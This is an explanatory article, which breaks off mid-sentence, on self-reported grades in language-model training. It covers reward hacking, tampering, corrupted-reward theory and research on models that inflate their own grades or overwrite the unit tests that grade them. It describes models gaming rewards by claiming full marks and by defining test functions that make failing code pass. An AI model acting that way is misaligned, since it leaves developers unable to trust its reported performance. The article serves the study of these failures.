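# Self-reported value: when the thing being judged influences its own grade

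## What it means for a grade to be self-reported

A grade is self-reported when the evidence for it comes from the thing being graded, or passes through that thing before reaching the grader. This is common in the training of language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots. Suppose a model summarizes a news article, is then told to score its own summary, and gives it 10 out of 10. The training program treats that 10 as the measure of success and adjusts the model to produce more of whatever earned it. The model could earn another 10 by writing better summaries or by becoming more likely to write "10". The training program cannot distinguish between these changes because it receives only the score the model wrote. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) starts from the same distinction.

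### How a model learns from grades

The policy is the model being trained or evaluated, viewed as a rule that turns inputs into outputs. A grade is the number or verdict an evaluator gives one output. A grade is also a reward when the training program uses it to update the policy.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) describes a common form of the training loop in four steps. First, the policy generates several outputs for one prompt, such as four summaries of the same article. The outputs differ because the policy picks its words partly at random. Second, an evaluator scores each output. Third, the program subtracts the group's average from every score (and usually divides by the spread of the scores). Fourth, it adjusts the policy's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make outputs above the average more likely and outputs below it less likely. If the four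 summaries score 5, 6, 7 and 6, the average is 6 and the differences are −1, 0, +1 and 0, so the adjustment makes the third summary more likely and the first less likely. The loop then repeats with other prompts, often for thousands of rounds.

As a formula, the update for one output is

Δθ ∝ (r − b) · ∇ log π(y | x)

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the policy produces output y for input x, and ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in which to move the parameters θ to make y more likely. The reward is r, and b is a baseline such as the group average. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert interprets the formula as the product of two factors, the direction that makes the output more likely and how good the output was. The article and the quality of the summary affect the second factor only through r, so training can teach the policy about quality only through the reward.

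### Why developers let models do the grading

People can supply the grades, but this is expensive. Lambert puts the cost of one human preference label (a person's verdict on which of two outputs is better) at about a dollar or more in 2026, and sometimes above ten dollars per prompt. The same label from a strong model costs less than a cent. That difference determines whether a small research group can run the experiment.

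Many tasks also lack an answer key, so developers write a rubric, a list of criteria for judging the response. In one of Lambert's examples, a museum curator asks for five obscure artefacts for an exhibition on the mysteries of the ancient world. The criteria include exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period, and a sense of intrigue. A simple program might be able to check the number, but deciding whether a text conveys intrigue takes a reader, and a model costs less than a person. Leading companies also use models this way. Anthropic writes in its 2026 announcement of a new constitution for its Claude models that Claude itself produces rankings of possible responses as training data.

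A judge is a model that grades outputs. It may be a separate model or the policy itself. A reference-free judge has no correct answer to compare with. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) prints the complete prompt for one such judge. The prompt contains a maths problem, a proposed solution, and a Yes-or-No question about whether the final answer is correct.

The alternative to a self-reported grade is an outside check, a test of correctness that the policy cannot influence, such as a stored answer key or hidden program tests. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, keeps an answer key out of every prompt and the training signal, and uses it only to audit the judge. An outside check can still be wrong. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, point out that a checker comparing strings of characters may reject "0.5" because the key has "1/2".

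### How an output can reach its own grade

Every useful grade depends on the output, since a better summary should score higher. A grade is self-reported when the output, or the text around it, can also change the grade in a way that doesn't depend on the output's quality. Africa and Ting formalize this distinction by calling an action task-focused if it affects what the evaluator observes only through the state of the world that the action brings about. In language-model training, there are at least five ways to influence a grade other than through the output's quality.

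- The model sets its own grade, or writes the test that its work must pass. A pupil who fills in her own report card is in the same position.
- The training program computes the reward from the policy's own confidence (the probability it assigns to its words) or from agreement among its own samples, which makes it an intrinsic reward. Imagine a quiz show that pays contestants for sounding certain and never looks up the answers.
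- A judge sees the answer before working out one of its own, and the answer pulls the judge's result towards itself, an effect called anchoring. Someone who hears "that comes to 84, doesn't it?" may nod without adding up the bill.
- A judge reads an explanation that accompanies the work, and the explanation raises the grade whether or not the work deserves it. A mechanic's fluent account of a repair can satisfy a customer who never lifts the bonnet.
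- A judge grades text that it generated itself and scores it higher for that reason. A cook on a blind tasting panel may favour the dish with her own seasoning.

One training set-up can contain several of these paths, and closing one leaves the rest open. In *SIGMA* (2026), for instance, a single model is both policy and judge. Each judgement runs as a separate call that contains the task and the response but not the reasoning that led to the response. This removes one kind of accompanying explanation, but the judge still receives an answer that the model itself wrote.

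The paths also differ in how much the policy has to learn before it can use them. It only has to write a digit to set its own grade, but to change a judge's verdict it has to find wording that works on that judge. Fewer wordings work on some judges than on others.

### Reward hacking and tampering

Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing the intended task better. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes it as optimising for what the checker accepts instead of the task itself. A standard example is long, confident answers that score well but help nobody. The term does not imply intent on the model's part, because the update rule strengthens whatever scored above average, including tricks.

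Tampering is the narrower case in which the policy raises its reward by altering the process that produces the feedback. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) describes two kinds. In the first, a system alters the reward function. For example, a machine that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer could design its own update that always returns the maximum reward. In the second, the system corrupts the information that the reward function receives. For example, a self-driving car could find a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, and stop driving.

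Older writing often calls tampering "wireheading", after experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains. Africa and Ting classify self-grading as wireheading because the policy writes the measurement directly. They argue that the classification matters because ordinary reward hacking calls for a better task specification, while wireheading calls for a design in which the policy has no control over the signal. The division is less clear when a judge assigns the grade. A persuasive wrong answer counts as hacking without tampering, because it leaves the judge's program and instructions untouched. Yet a more careful rubric will not necessarily fix the problem, since the judge may still read the same persuasive text.

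### Two ways to measure a judge's errors

Suppose a policy answers 100 maths questions and an answer key shows that 40 answers are correct and 60 wrong. A reference-free judge accepts 32 of the correct answers and 16 of the wrong ones.

The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that the judge accepts, here 16 out of 60, or 27%. One real false positive from Wang's training logs was a solution to a problem about three children who drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures. It got every step right except the last, where it gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

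The judge–truth gap is the share of outputs the judge accepts minus the share that are correct. This judge accepts 48 of the 100 answers and 40 are correct, so the gap is 8 percentage points. Zhou breaks the gap into two parts:

gap = (share wrong × false-positive rate) − (share correct × share of correct outputs rejected)

With these numbers, the gap is 16 points minus 8, or 8 points. Opposite errors can cancel out. If the judge had rejected 16 correct answers instead of 8, the gap would be zero even though the judge had still accepted 16 wrong ones. The gap can never exceed the share of outputs that are wrong, which is 60 points here.

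Calculating both measures requires the answer key. The judge alone gives only the 48. Without an outside check, its grades can become unfalsifiable, meaning the evaluating system would receive the same data whether the grades were right or wrong.

### Noise, bias and influence

A grade can be unreliable because it is noisy, because it is biased, or because the thing being graded can influence it. People often don't distinguish between these faults, but they have very different effects on training.

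Noise is error that depends only on chance, given whether the output is correct. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, model it as flipping the verdict with a fixed probability, so the judge's error rates stay the same throughout training. Suppose a judge randomly accepts one in five wrong answers and rejects one in five correct ones. Correct answers then earn 0.8 on average and wrong answers 0.2. The difference has shrunk from 1 to 0.6, but correct answers still earn more. In the mathematical analysis by Rad and colleagues, training under such noise reaches the same end point more slowly, as long as the judge accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. If it accepts wrong answers more often, training pushes the model towards them. Gupta and Joshi add that with a fixed training budget, slower learning can also mean lower final accuracy.

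Bias is a consistent error. In the loop above, it is harmless if it raises every score equally. If the judge adds 2 to every score, then 5, 6, 7 and 6 become 7, 8, 9 and 8, the average rises from 6 to 8, and the differences from the average are still −1, 0, +1 and 0. Bias can also affect only particular questions. An answer key with five wrong entries rewards wrong answers to those five questions and can do real damage, but the policy cannot add a sixth wrong entry. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while model labels have low noise and high bias.

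A policy can influence its own grade when the judge's error depends on something the policy can vary. If a judge favours long answers, for example, the policy can raise its grade by writing longer ones. Only this kind of error grows with more training against the same judge, because training reinforces outputs that score well, including those the judge overrates.

Suppose that 5 of the 60 wrong answers among the 100 use a shortcut, rounding every figure to a neat whole number, and that the judge accepts all 5. It accepts the other 55 wrong answers one time in five and correct answers four times in five, so it still accepts 32 correct answers and 16 wrong ones. In each round, a simplified training rule keeps the accepted answers and trains the policy to produce each type of answer in proportion to its share of them, while the judge stays the same.

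| Round | Correct answers per 100 | Accepted per 100 | False-positive rate | Judge–truth gap (points) | Correct per 100 if the shortcut had no special appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 48 | 27% | 8 | 40 |
| 3 | 79 | 83 | 94% | 4 | 98 |
| 10 | 46 | 91 | 100% | 45 | 100 |
| 20 | 8 | 98 | 100% | 90 | 100 |

With the noisy judge in the last column, which treats the shortcut like any other wrong answer, more training only helps. In the other columns, accuracy rises, peaks and collapses, while the acceptance rate, the only figure visible without an answer key, keeps rising. Lambert calls this over-optimisation, a recurring pattern in which the training reward keeps rising after real quality has begun to fall. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) states the rule behind it, that an optimiser converges to the decision boundary of whatever grades it, which differs from the boundary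 of the task. By round 3, accuracy has nearly doubled and the gap has narrowed to 4 points, so the gap alone would have given no warning that the judge now accepts almost every remaining wrong answer.

The shortcut does not always take over when a policy can influence its grade. It has to appear among the sampled outputs, since the update can only strengthen what the policy produces, and it has to score higher than honest work. If the judge accepted the shortcut 60% of the time and correct answers 80% of the time, correct answers would displace the shortcut. If it accepted both 80% of the time, the shortcut would neither spread nor fade, and accuracy would settle at 89%. A model that grades its own summaries usually meets both conditions from the start, because it can write "10" under any summary, and a 10 is higher than an honest 6.

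## When a self-reported value cannot be checked

When a model writes "10" under its own summary, the training program has nothing to compare the 10 with. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies the general problem of learning from reward readings that may be wrong. In reinforcement learning, a system called an agent takes actions, receives rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. The training loop for language models is one form of this.

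### Self-observing states

A state is a situation an agent can be in, such as standing in the kitchen. Everitt and colleagues observe that in ordinary reinforcement learning every state is self-observing, meaning the agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state. In one of their examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum reward. The robot can also read its sensor in the kitchen and the hall, but those readings don't tell it the shower's reward. Every reading about the shower comes from the shower, where the sensor is faulty, so no later reading contradicts the first one.

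The same thing can happen when the sensor works but the reward is badly chosen. In 2016 Amodei and Clark trained an agent on a boat-racing game, and it found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly. Circling scored about 20% more than a winning strategy, although the boat lost every race. Everitt and colleagues treat both cases as corrupt reward, because in both the agent receives more reward in a particular state than the designers would want to give it.

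### True reward, observed reward and corruption

The usual mathematical model of such a problem is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward for each state. Everitt and colleagues split the reward in two. The true reward R(s), a number between 0 and 1, is what the designers intend for state s. The observed reward R̂(s) is the number the agent receives. A corruption function C links them:

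R̂(s) = C(s, R(s))

C turns every true reward into 1 in the shower and leaves it unchanged in the kitchen. The agent sees only the resulting reward, R̂, but its real performance depends on the true reward, R.

Because C depends on the state, the error, unlike noise, is the same on every visit to a given state. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) uses a model in which an adversary can replace a reward with any number, but only on a random fraction of time steps. If that fraction is small, most readings in any one state are uncorrupted, and a learner that returns often enough can discount the rest. Returning doesn't help the robot in the shower, because the reading there is 1 on every visit.

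The corruption function grew out of the older idea of self-delusion. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau imagined an agent with a "delusion box", a program the agent writes that alters its observations before they arrive. They argued that a reward-seeking agent would set the box to output the maximum reward of 1 once it was confident enough that the box existed. If the agent expected an average reward of 0.5 without the box, a probability above two-thirds would be enough. They also argued that agents built to reach a goal or to predict their observations would use the box, but that an agent built to gain knowledge would not keep using it, because invented observations would teach it nothing about the outside world. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) notes that these arguments are not complete proofs, and Ring and Orseau avoid the word "theorem". *Avoiding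 Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) then tied the distortion to the state of the environment, such as one in which the agent has modified its sensor to report 1. The 2017 model keeps this dependence on the state and also covers errors that the agent did nothing to cause. However, its corruption function is fixed, so it does not cover an agent that builds a delusion box around itself. Everitt and colleagues list that case as an open question.

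### Mirror worlds and the no-free-lunch theorem

Everitt and colleagues use regret to state what an agent can achieve. A world here is one complete specification of the transitions, true rewards and corruption. An agent's regret in a world is the total true reward the best policy for that world would collect, minus the total the agent collects. Its worst-case regret is the largest regret it has in any world that might be the real one.

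"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves a no-free-lunch theorem for an agent that cannot rule out any combination of true rewards and corruption function. For such an agent, every policy has a worst-case regret at least half as large as the maximum possible, and neither more data nor a better learning algorithm helps.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror world. In the mirror world, the true reward of each state is 1 − R(s) instead of R(s), and the corruption function reverses its input before doing what it did before. The two reversals cancel:

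C(s, 1 − (1 − R(s))) = C(s, R(s)) = R̂(s)

The observed rewards are therefore identical in both worlds. A policy chooses its actions from what it has observed, so it behaves the same way in both. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at every step, and so to t over t steps.

Let M be the highest total that any policy can collect in the original world, m the lowest, and G the total that the agent collects. The agent's regret in the original world is M − G. In the mirror world the agent collects t − G. The best total there is t − m, because the policy that did worst in the original world does best in the mirror. Regret in the mirror world is therefore

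(t − m) − (t − G) = G − m

The two regrets add up to M − m whatever the agent does, so one of them is at least half of that. Applying the argument to the world where M − m is largest gives the theorem.

Suppose the robot spends 100 steps in two rooms, and its sensor always reads 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen. Either the sensor is accurate, or it reverses every value and the kitchen is the valuable room. A robot that spends 70 steps in the shower misses 30 of the 100 possible points if the sensor is accurate and 70 if it reverses them. Splitting the time evenly reduces the worst-case loss to 50 points, and no policy can reduce it further.

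Everitt and colleagues call the result unsurprising, since a class of worlds that allows every corruption has effectively no connection between observed and true reward. The proof does show that the missing information has to come from outside the observed reward. Anyone who trusts a sensor has already ruled out the mirror world, perhaps because an engineer tested the sensor against something else. The sensor's own readings could not have justified ruling it out.

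Simplicity is a weak reason to dismiss the mirror world. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) examined the appeal to simplicity in a related problem, inferring what people want from what they do. A person who drinks tea every day may like tea and choose well, or dislike tea and reliably choose badly. Turning a description of the first person into a description of the second takes little more than two minus signs, one on the preferences and one on the method of choosing, so a preference for simple explanations hardly helps to decide between them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring preferences requires an assumption about how people choose, which behaviour alone cannot supply. The parallel with rewards is imperfect, because an honest sensor is simpler to describe than a reversed one, but the reversal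 again adds only a little to the description.

### Why knowing about corruption is not enough

Mirror worlds are extreme, so Everitt and colleagues also study milder conditions. They assume that at most q states are corrupt and that the designers may know that some other states are safe, such as the laboratory where they have checked the sensor. They also assume an easy environment, where the agent can get from any state to any other and stay in any state, and where high true rewards are common among the states that might be corrupt.

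An agent that simply maximises the observed reward still goes to the shower. A Bayesian agent instead treats readings only as evidence. It starts with a probability for every world in the class, updates these probabilities as readings come in, and maximises the expected true reward. If it concludes that a high reading is probably false, it avoids that state. Everitt and colleagues prove that this agent can still do almost as badly as possible. With n possibly corrupt states, both agents can lose 1 − 1/n per step in the long run, where the maximum possible loss is 1.

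An agent faces ten rooms, none of which the designers know to be safe. It reads 0.1 in the first room, 0.2 in the second, and so on up to 1.0 in the tenth, and it knows that at most two rooms are corrupt. Returning to a room only produces the same number, so the agent's initial probabilities decide which room looks best. Suppose it distrusts perfect scores and settles in room 9. It would see the same ten readings if room 9 were really worth 0.1 and room 1 were really worth 1. The agent cannot rule this out, because only those two rooms would be corrupt. If it is true, the agent loses 0.9 on every step and never finds out. Different initial probabilities would only change the circumstances in which the agent loses. An agent that settled in room 1, for instance, would lose 0.9 on every step if no room were corrupt.

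The theorem requires initial probabilities that make one state look strictly better than all the others after some set of readings. Nearly all initial probabilities do this, and the exceptions are highly uniform and leave the agent indifferent.

This result concerns the worst world in the class, which may be very improbable. By construction, the Bayesian agent maximises expected true reward under its own initial probabilities, so it will do well on average if those are sensible. But it has no guarantee of doing well, and it cannot find out from its readings that its initial probabilities were poor.

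### Looking at one state from another

Everitt and colleagues change the outcome with a decoupled version of the model, in which an agent in one state may receive a reading about a different state. For example, the robot in the kitchen could ask a person whether standing in the shower is worth anything. Corruption then depends on where the agent receives the reading, not on which state the reading describes. A wet sensor may distort everything the robot learns in the shower, but it doesn't affect an answer the robot hears in the kitchen. Later methods known as decoupled approval apply the same idea to individual actions.

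The smallest example has two rooms, A and B, each worth 0 or 1. The agent knows that at most one room is corrupt.

| | Readings in room A | Readings in room B | Possible true values (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-observation | A is 0 | B is 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |
| Cross-observation | A is 0, B is 1 | A is 0, B is 1 | (0, 1) |

The agent knows that at most one room is corrupt. With self-observation, the true values could be (0, 1) if both readings are right, (0, 0) if room B is corrupt, or (1, 1) if room A is corrupt. The agent can exclude only (1, 0), which would require both rooms to be corrupt. With cross-observation, each room provides readings about both rooms. Any truth other than (0, 1) would then make readings in both rooms wrong, so the agent can conclude that the true values are (0, 1).

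When at most q states are corrupt, the general theorem guarantees that an agent can learn every true reward if it can observe each state either from at least one state that the designers know to be safe or from more than 2q states. A reading from a safe state is correct. Without one, the agent can rely on a majority vote, because at most q readings are wrong, at least q + 1 are right, and the right ones all agree. If two states may be corrupt, five observers are enough, but four could split two against two.

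The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the two-room example, each room has only two observers and q is 1, so the number of observers does not exceed 2q. The agent still succeeds because the readings happen to agree. If room A had given (0, 1) and room B had given (1, 0), the agent would have known that one room was corrupt, but not which. A third observer would have broken the tie.

Ordinary reinforcement learning fails the condition as soon as any corruption is possible. Each state has exactly one observer, itself, and 1 is greater than 2q only when q is 0. Everitt and colleagues apply the same test to three other ways of teaching an agent:

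- An agent that watches a human expert learns mostly about states within a few steps of the current one, so it may have too few observers. In one of their examples, a perception fault in a single state makes a person who wants to leave look like a person who wants to stay. The movements that follow are equally likely on either reading, so the agent cannot discover the fault.
- An agent that learns values from stories can hear about almost any state from many places, so it can plausibly have more than 2q observers for each.
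- An agent that sometimes receives careful human evaluations can receive them in the laboratory, which serves as a safe state.

When the condition holds, the average regret per step shrinks towards zero for the same kind of Bayesian agent that could fail in the ten rooms, though this may take a very long time. In the proof, the agent wanders at random until it has seen every state from every place it needs, and the upper limit on the expected time grows exponentially with the distance between states. For 100 states, two actions and a typical journey of ten steps, this limit is about 42 trillion steps. A sensible search would be much faster, but the theorem guarantees only that the time is finite.

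### A partial remedy: quantilisation

When an agent has no second observer, it can at least avoid seeking the highest reading. A quantilising agent chooses at random among all states whose reading exceeds some threshold. If few of those states are corrupt, it will probably choose one with an accurate reading. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed the method for systems whose stated goal leaves out something that matters.

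How much this helps depends on how rare corruption is. In the easy environments described above, with q corrupt states out of N, Everitt and colleagues prove that a well-chosen threshold limits the long-run loss per step to

1 − (1 − √(q/N))²

With one corrupt state in a thousand, the limit is about 0.06. In the ten-room example, where two rooms may be corrupt, it is 0.69, which is better than 0.9 but still high.

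They also ran a simulation on a small grid of tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, and one goal tile had a true reward of 0.9. After a million steps, Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, averaged an observed reward of 0.92 and a true reward of 0.009. With the best of three thresholds, quantilising agents averaged a true reward of 0.38, and 0.77 when the grid had four goal tiles. Results varied widely between runs, as one would expect of a method that chooses at random where to stay. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, adds that ordinary quantilisers do poorly in repeated games.

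### What the theorems assume

The positive result depends on a limit on corruption, q, that someone has to know from a source other than the readings. An agent that assumes q is 1 when it is really 3 may take a vote and confidently get the wrong answer.

The limit also makes sense only if faults do not spread between observers. The theorem does not require observers to be statistically independent, but its limit applies to the number that are wrong at once. If five language-model judges share a weakness for long answers, a single long answer can mislead all five, and their vote is then no more reliable than one judge's opinion.

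Three further assumptions simplify the mathematics: the number of states is finite, corruption is the same on every visit, and the agent always knows which state it is in. Everitt and colleagues list all three as open questions. The first fits language models badly, because the natural counterpart of a state is a prompt together with the model's output, and there are far too many combinations to visit each one. A model has to generalise from the outputs it has tried to those it has not, and its errors generalise too. A judge that overrates long answers does so for a huge number of outputs, so it would be wrong to assume "at most q corrupt states" with a small q.

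The theorems also do not establish how often corruption occurs or how serious it usually is. A judge that is usually right may work well for a long time if the policy it grades has not found the judge's weak points. But the theorems show that the judge's verdicts alone cannot confirm that it is working well.

### A precise meaning for "unfalsifiable"

The mirror-world argument supplies an exact definition. Take a grade, the system that relies on it, and the set of worlds that the system cannot rule out in advance. The grade is unfalsifiable for that system if the set contains two worlds that satisfy both of these conditions:

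1. One of the two is the real world, and the grade is right in one and wrong in the other.
2. Both worlds give the same probability to every sequence of data that the system could receive, whatever policy it follows.

Statisticians would say the data do not identify whether the grade is right. An unfalsifiable grade can still be right. In the two-room example with self-observation, the reading of 1 for room B is unfalsifiable even if room B really is worth 1, because values of (0, 0) would have produced the same data.

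Under this definition, running the same loop for longer does not make a grade checkable. New data can, if it distinguishes between the worlds, as the readings from the other room did. An assumption can too, if it rules out one of the worlds, as when an engineer guarantees that room B is safe.

Whether a self-reported value is unfalsifiable depends on the system checking it. If a language model gives its own summary a 10, the training loop cannot falsify that score, but a person who reads the article may see at once that the summary has the main fact wrong. The evidence was available but was not used to calculate the reward. An answer key used only for auditing, like Zhou's, can likewise refute a judge whose verdicts the training loop cannot check. Such a key protects people who read the audit, but it doesn't affect the policy until someone acts on the result.

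A grade is unfalsifiable for everyone only if no feasible observation could distinguish the two worlds. That is a far stronger claim, and the theorems do not establish it for any real judge. Some grades may come close, such as a grade for conveying "a sense of intrigue", which has no answer key. The best available check in that case is a group of readers who do not share the judge's weaknesses.

Two related theories describe agents that cannot observe the feedback they need. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) study agents whose rewards are sometimes hidden, for instance because the human supervisor has gone home. They group together all the worlds that an agent cannot tell apart and call a problem unsolvable if some reward stays hidden permanently. Their algorithm assumes the worst about rewards it can never see, so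 it chooses a path to gold bars over a path to an unseen object that could be a snake or a treasure chest. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) covers a related family of problems and uses the word "hopeless" for games in which the feedback cannot distinguish between actions that might each be best. Worst-case regret in these games grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while in games with good enough feedback it grows only with about the square root of that number.

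Pessimism works for hidden rewards because the agent can tell which ones are missing. Kazemipour and colleagues explicitly assume that the monitor passes on either the true reward or nothing. A self-reported grade breaks that assumption. It looks like any other number, so the loop cannot identify the doubtful cases and treat them pessimistically.

Refuting evidence helps only if the system uses it. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (Nik Khah, 2026) tests whether language models do, using mirror worlds built from text. A model reads the log of a game with two buttons, exactly one of which pays a point, and a scorekeeper who reports each result. In one pair of worlds, the reports reverse after round 4, either because the buttons have swapped or because the scorekeeper has started reporting the opposite of every result. The two logs are identical. Nik Khah then adds one line,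 an independent record of what a later round actually paid. If the record matches the report, the scorekeeper is honest. One line is enough only because the rules state that a scorekeeper who starts lying lies in every later round. This assumption serves the same purpose as the limit q.

Qwen2.5-72B, the largest model in the test, caught every lying scorekeeper but was much worse at clearing honest ones. When nothing had changed and the record agreed with the report, it still called the scorekeeper a liar 38% of the time, although it made no errors when the prompt stated the truth. When the buttons had swapped, it called honest scorekeepers liars 58% of the time, but that figure is less reliable because the model also got 11% of those cases wrong when the prompt stated the truth. The models in the test are old by the standards of late 2026 and had to reply with a single letter, without written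 reasoning, so the percentages may not apply to newer systems that reason first.

In a separate prompt, Nik Khah also asked the models which of two new buttons would pay according to the same log. When the Qwen models had correctly identified the scorekeeper as a liar, they still chose the scorekeeper's preferred button more than 80% of the time.

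## Models that set their own grade or write their own tests

The most direct way for a model to influence its grade is to write the grade. Africa and Ting describe this case with a simple setup in which every action has two parts, an answer y and a grade g between 0 and 1. The designers care about the quality of the answer, but the training program uses g as the reward. In the notation of the corruption model, R̂ = g regardless of the true reward R. In self-rewarding training, which is similar but less direct, a model judges a finished answer against written criteria.

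### Why claiming full marks wins

Africa and Ting prove that claiming full marks beats any honest action. They assume that the model can claim full marks in every situation, that the claim always earns a reward of 1, and that an honest action earns at most r on average, where r is less than 1.

Later rewards count for less than immediate ones. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. A model that claims full marks at every step therefore collects

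1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

No policy can collect more, because no single reward exceeds 1. Now suppose the model grades itself honestly once and afterwards does whatever pays best. It collects at most r in the first step and at most γ/(1 − γ) after that. Honesty in that one step therefore costs it at least

1/(1 − γ) − [r + γ/(1 − γ)] = 1 − r

If γ is 0.9 and r is 0.6, a model that always claims full marks collects 10, and a model that is honest once collects at most 9.6.

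Most of this result is already in the assumptions. For a single step, it only restates that 1 is more than r. The proof adds that later steps never change the comparison, because the model can claim full marks at each of them whether or not it is honest now. Without that assumption, the conclusion can fail. Suppose an auditor checks one grade in ten and, on finding an inflated one, gives the model 0 at every later step. With the same numbers, a model that always inflates its grade collects about 5.3 on average, and a model that is always honest and earns 0.6 each time collects 6.

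The lemma describes the best possible policy, which a few hundred rounds of training may not reach. The answer has no effect on the reward, so the lemma implies nothing about it. Inflating the grade gains 1 − r, so the incentive to inflate is largest on tasks where honest grades would be low.

### What happened when the grade counted

Africa and Ting tested the prediction on two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic, and summarised news articles in one sentence each. An outside program scored the summaries with ROUGE, which measures how much their wording overlaps with a reference summary. Training ran for 500 rounds over 100 examples, so each example came up five times. The researchers compared three conditions.

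| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | What sets the reward? | Average grade minus average score, summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No | Outside score | No grade |
| Ignored grade | Yes | Outside score | About 0.55 |
| Self-grade | Yes | The model's own grade | About 0.92 |

When Llama's own grade set its reward on summarisation, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its ROUGE score stayed near 0.05. Under outside grading, it scored about 0.20.

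The lemma explains the high reward but not the poor summaries. The update rule, which here used a running average of earlier rewards as its baseline, probably explains those. Early in training, the rule strengthens whatever text came before a high grade, whether the text was good or bad. Once almost every grade is at the maximum, the reward nearly equals the baseline, so the rule barely changes the model.

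Mistral still scored 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that a capable enough model may treat good work and inflation as two sources of reward that add together. That is doubtful, because a correct sum added nothing to the reward in this condition. Mistral may already have been able to do most single-digit sums before training, and a nearly constant reward would have left that ability unchanged.

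The ignored-grade condition separates the effect of the incentive from the effect of asking for a grade. It uses the same two-step prompt as the self-grade condition and differs only in that the grade does not determine the reward. On summarisation, letting the grade count raised inflation from 0.55 to 0.92. Inflation is the grade minus the score, and the score fell, so part of the increase came from worse summaries. If the models in the ignored-grade condition scored about 0.20, like the control, then worse summaries account for about 0.15 of the 0.37 increase and higher grades for the rest.

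Africa and Ting conclude that inflation is worst on ambiguous tasks, since it reached only about 0.20 on sentiment. This comparison is imperfect because a grade cannot exceed 1, which limits inflation to 1 minus the score. A model that classifies 80% of reviews correctly and always claims full marks has an inflation of only 0.20, the maximum possible at that score.

### Why ignored grades were still too high

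An inflation of 0.55 can occur even when a high grade earns nothing, because an accurate grade earns nothing either. If ROUGE scores a summary at 0.2, the model receives a reward of 0.2 whether it graded itself 0.2 or 0.9. Training therefore puts no direct pressure on the model to correct whatever grading habits it started with, which Africa and Ting call baseline overconfidence. Rewarding the self-report for accuracy would supply that pressure, which is the idea behind training models to make confessions.

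Part of the 0.55 may also come from a mismatch between two scales. A good summary can get a low ROUGE score because it uses different words from the reference. If a model gives such a summary 0.75 and ROUGE gives it 0.20, the difference counts as inflation, although a human reader might agree with the model's grade. On arithmetic and sentiment, where answers are either right or wrong, inflation in the ignored-grade condition was close to zero or negative.

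Africa and Ting point out that they tested only two small models on three tasks, and that writing a high number is a very simple form of manipulation. Larger models might resist it or find subtler forms. They also warn that ignoring the grade may not be enough for a model that understands what its self-assessments are used for. A flattering self-assessment could affect whether people trust the model, whether a company deploys it, or which outputs go into later training. Self-assessments had no such consequences in the experiment, so it could not test for this.

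One question in discussion of the paper was whether longer training would help, since Llama's arithmetic score seemed to rise at the very end of the run. The rise was within wide error bands, and there is little reason to expect a recovery once the reward is saturated. Having two models grade each other might not help either, because each could learn what the other rewards, and the grades would still become inflated, only less directly. Even if a model always graded itself honestly, learning from its own grades on a task like summarisation would make it drift towards its own preferences, whereas human graders pull it towards what people like.

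### When the model can replace the tests

In programming, a computer can check a model's work by running the code. Developers do this with unit tests, small programs that supply an input and compare the result with the expected one. The tests only help if the model cannot change them.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026; earlier version presented in December 2025) studies an environment where a model can replace the tests that grade it. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, solves programming exercises from the website LeetCode. Each prompt names the function that will test the solution but does not show its code. If the model's response defines a function with the same name, that definition replaces the real tests. Nobody tells the model this. It is like a model that writes its own grade, except that it has to discover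 the opportunity and write a few lines of code instead of a digit.

Wong and colleagues keep the real tests and use them to classify every response. A response counts as reward hacking if its code passes the model's own tests but fails the real ones. They classify a response separately if it replaces the tests but its code passes the real ones anyway, or if its code fails the replacement tests. A training run counts as hacked if hacks outnumber correct solutions, or if the model gives fewer than half as many correct answers as it did before training.

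Before training, the model replaced the test function in about 0.09% of its responses, or about once every four training steps at 256 responses per step. In the December 2025 experiments, that was enough for hacking to become dominant within about 80 to 100 steps in every run without a countermeasure. Afterwards, the model hacked 79% of the test problems and replaced the tests in another 14% even though its code was correct. The final evaluation used different function names, so the model had learned more than a particular function name.

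The reward explains why such a rare behaviour spread. A response earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiles, so a correct solution and a successful hack both earned 3.5. Honest work could earn full marks here, unlike in the self-grading lemma. But the model solved only about 20% of the problems at the start, so an honest attempt earned on average about

0.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.1

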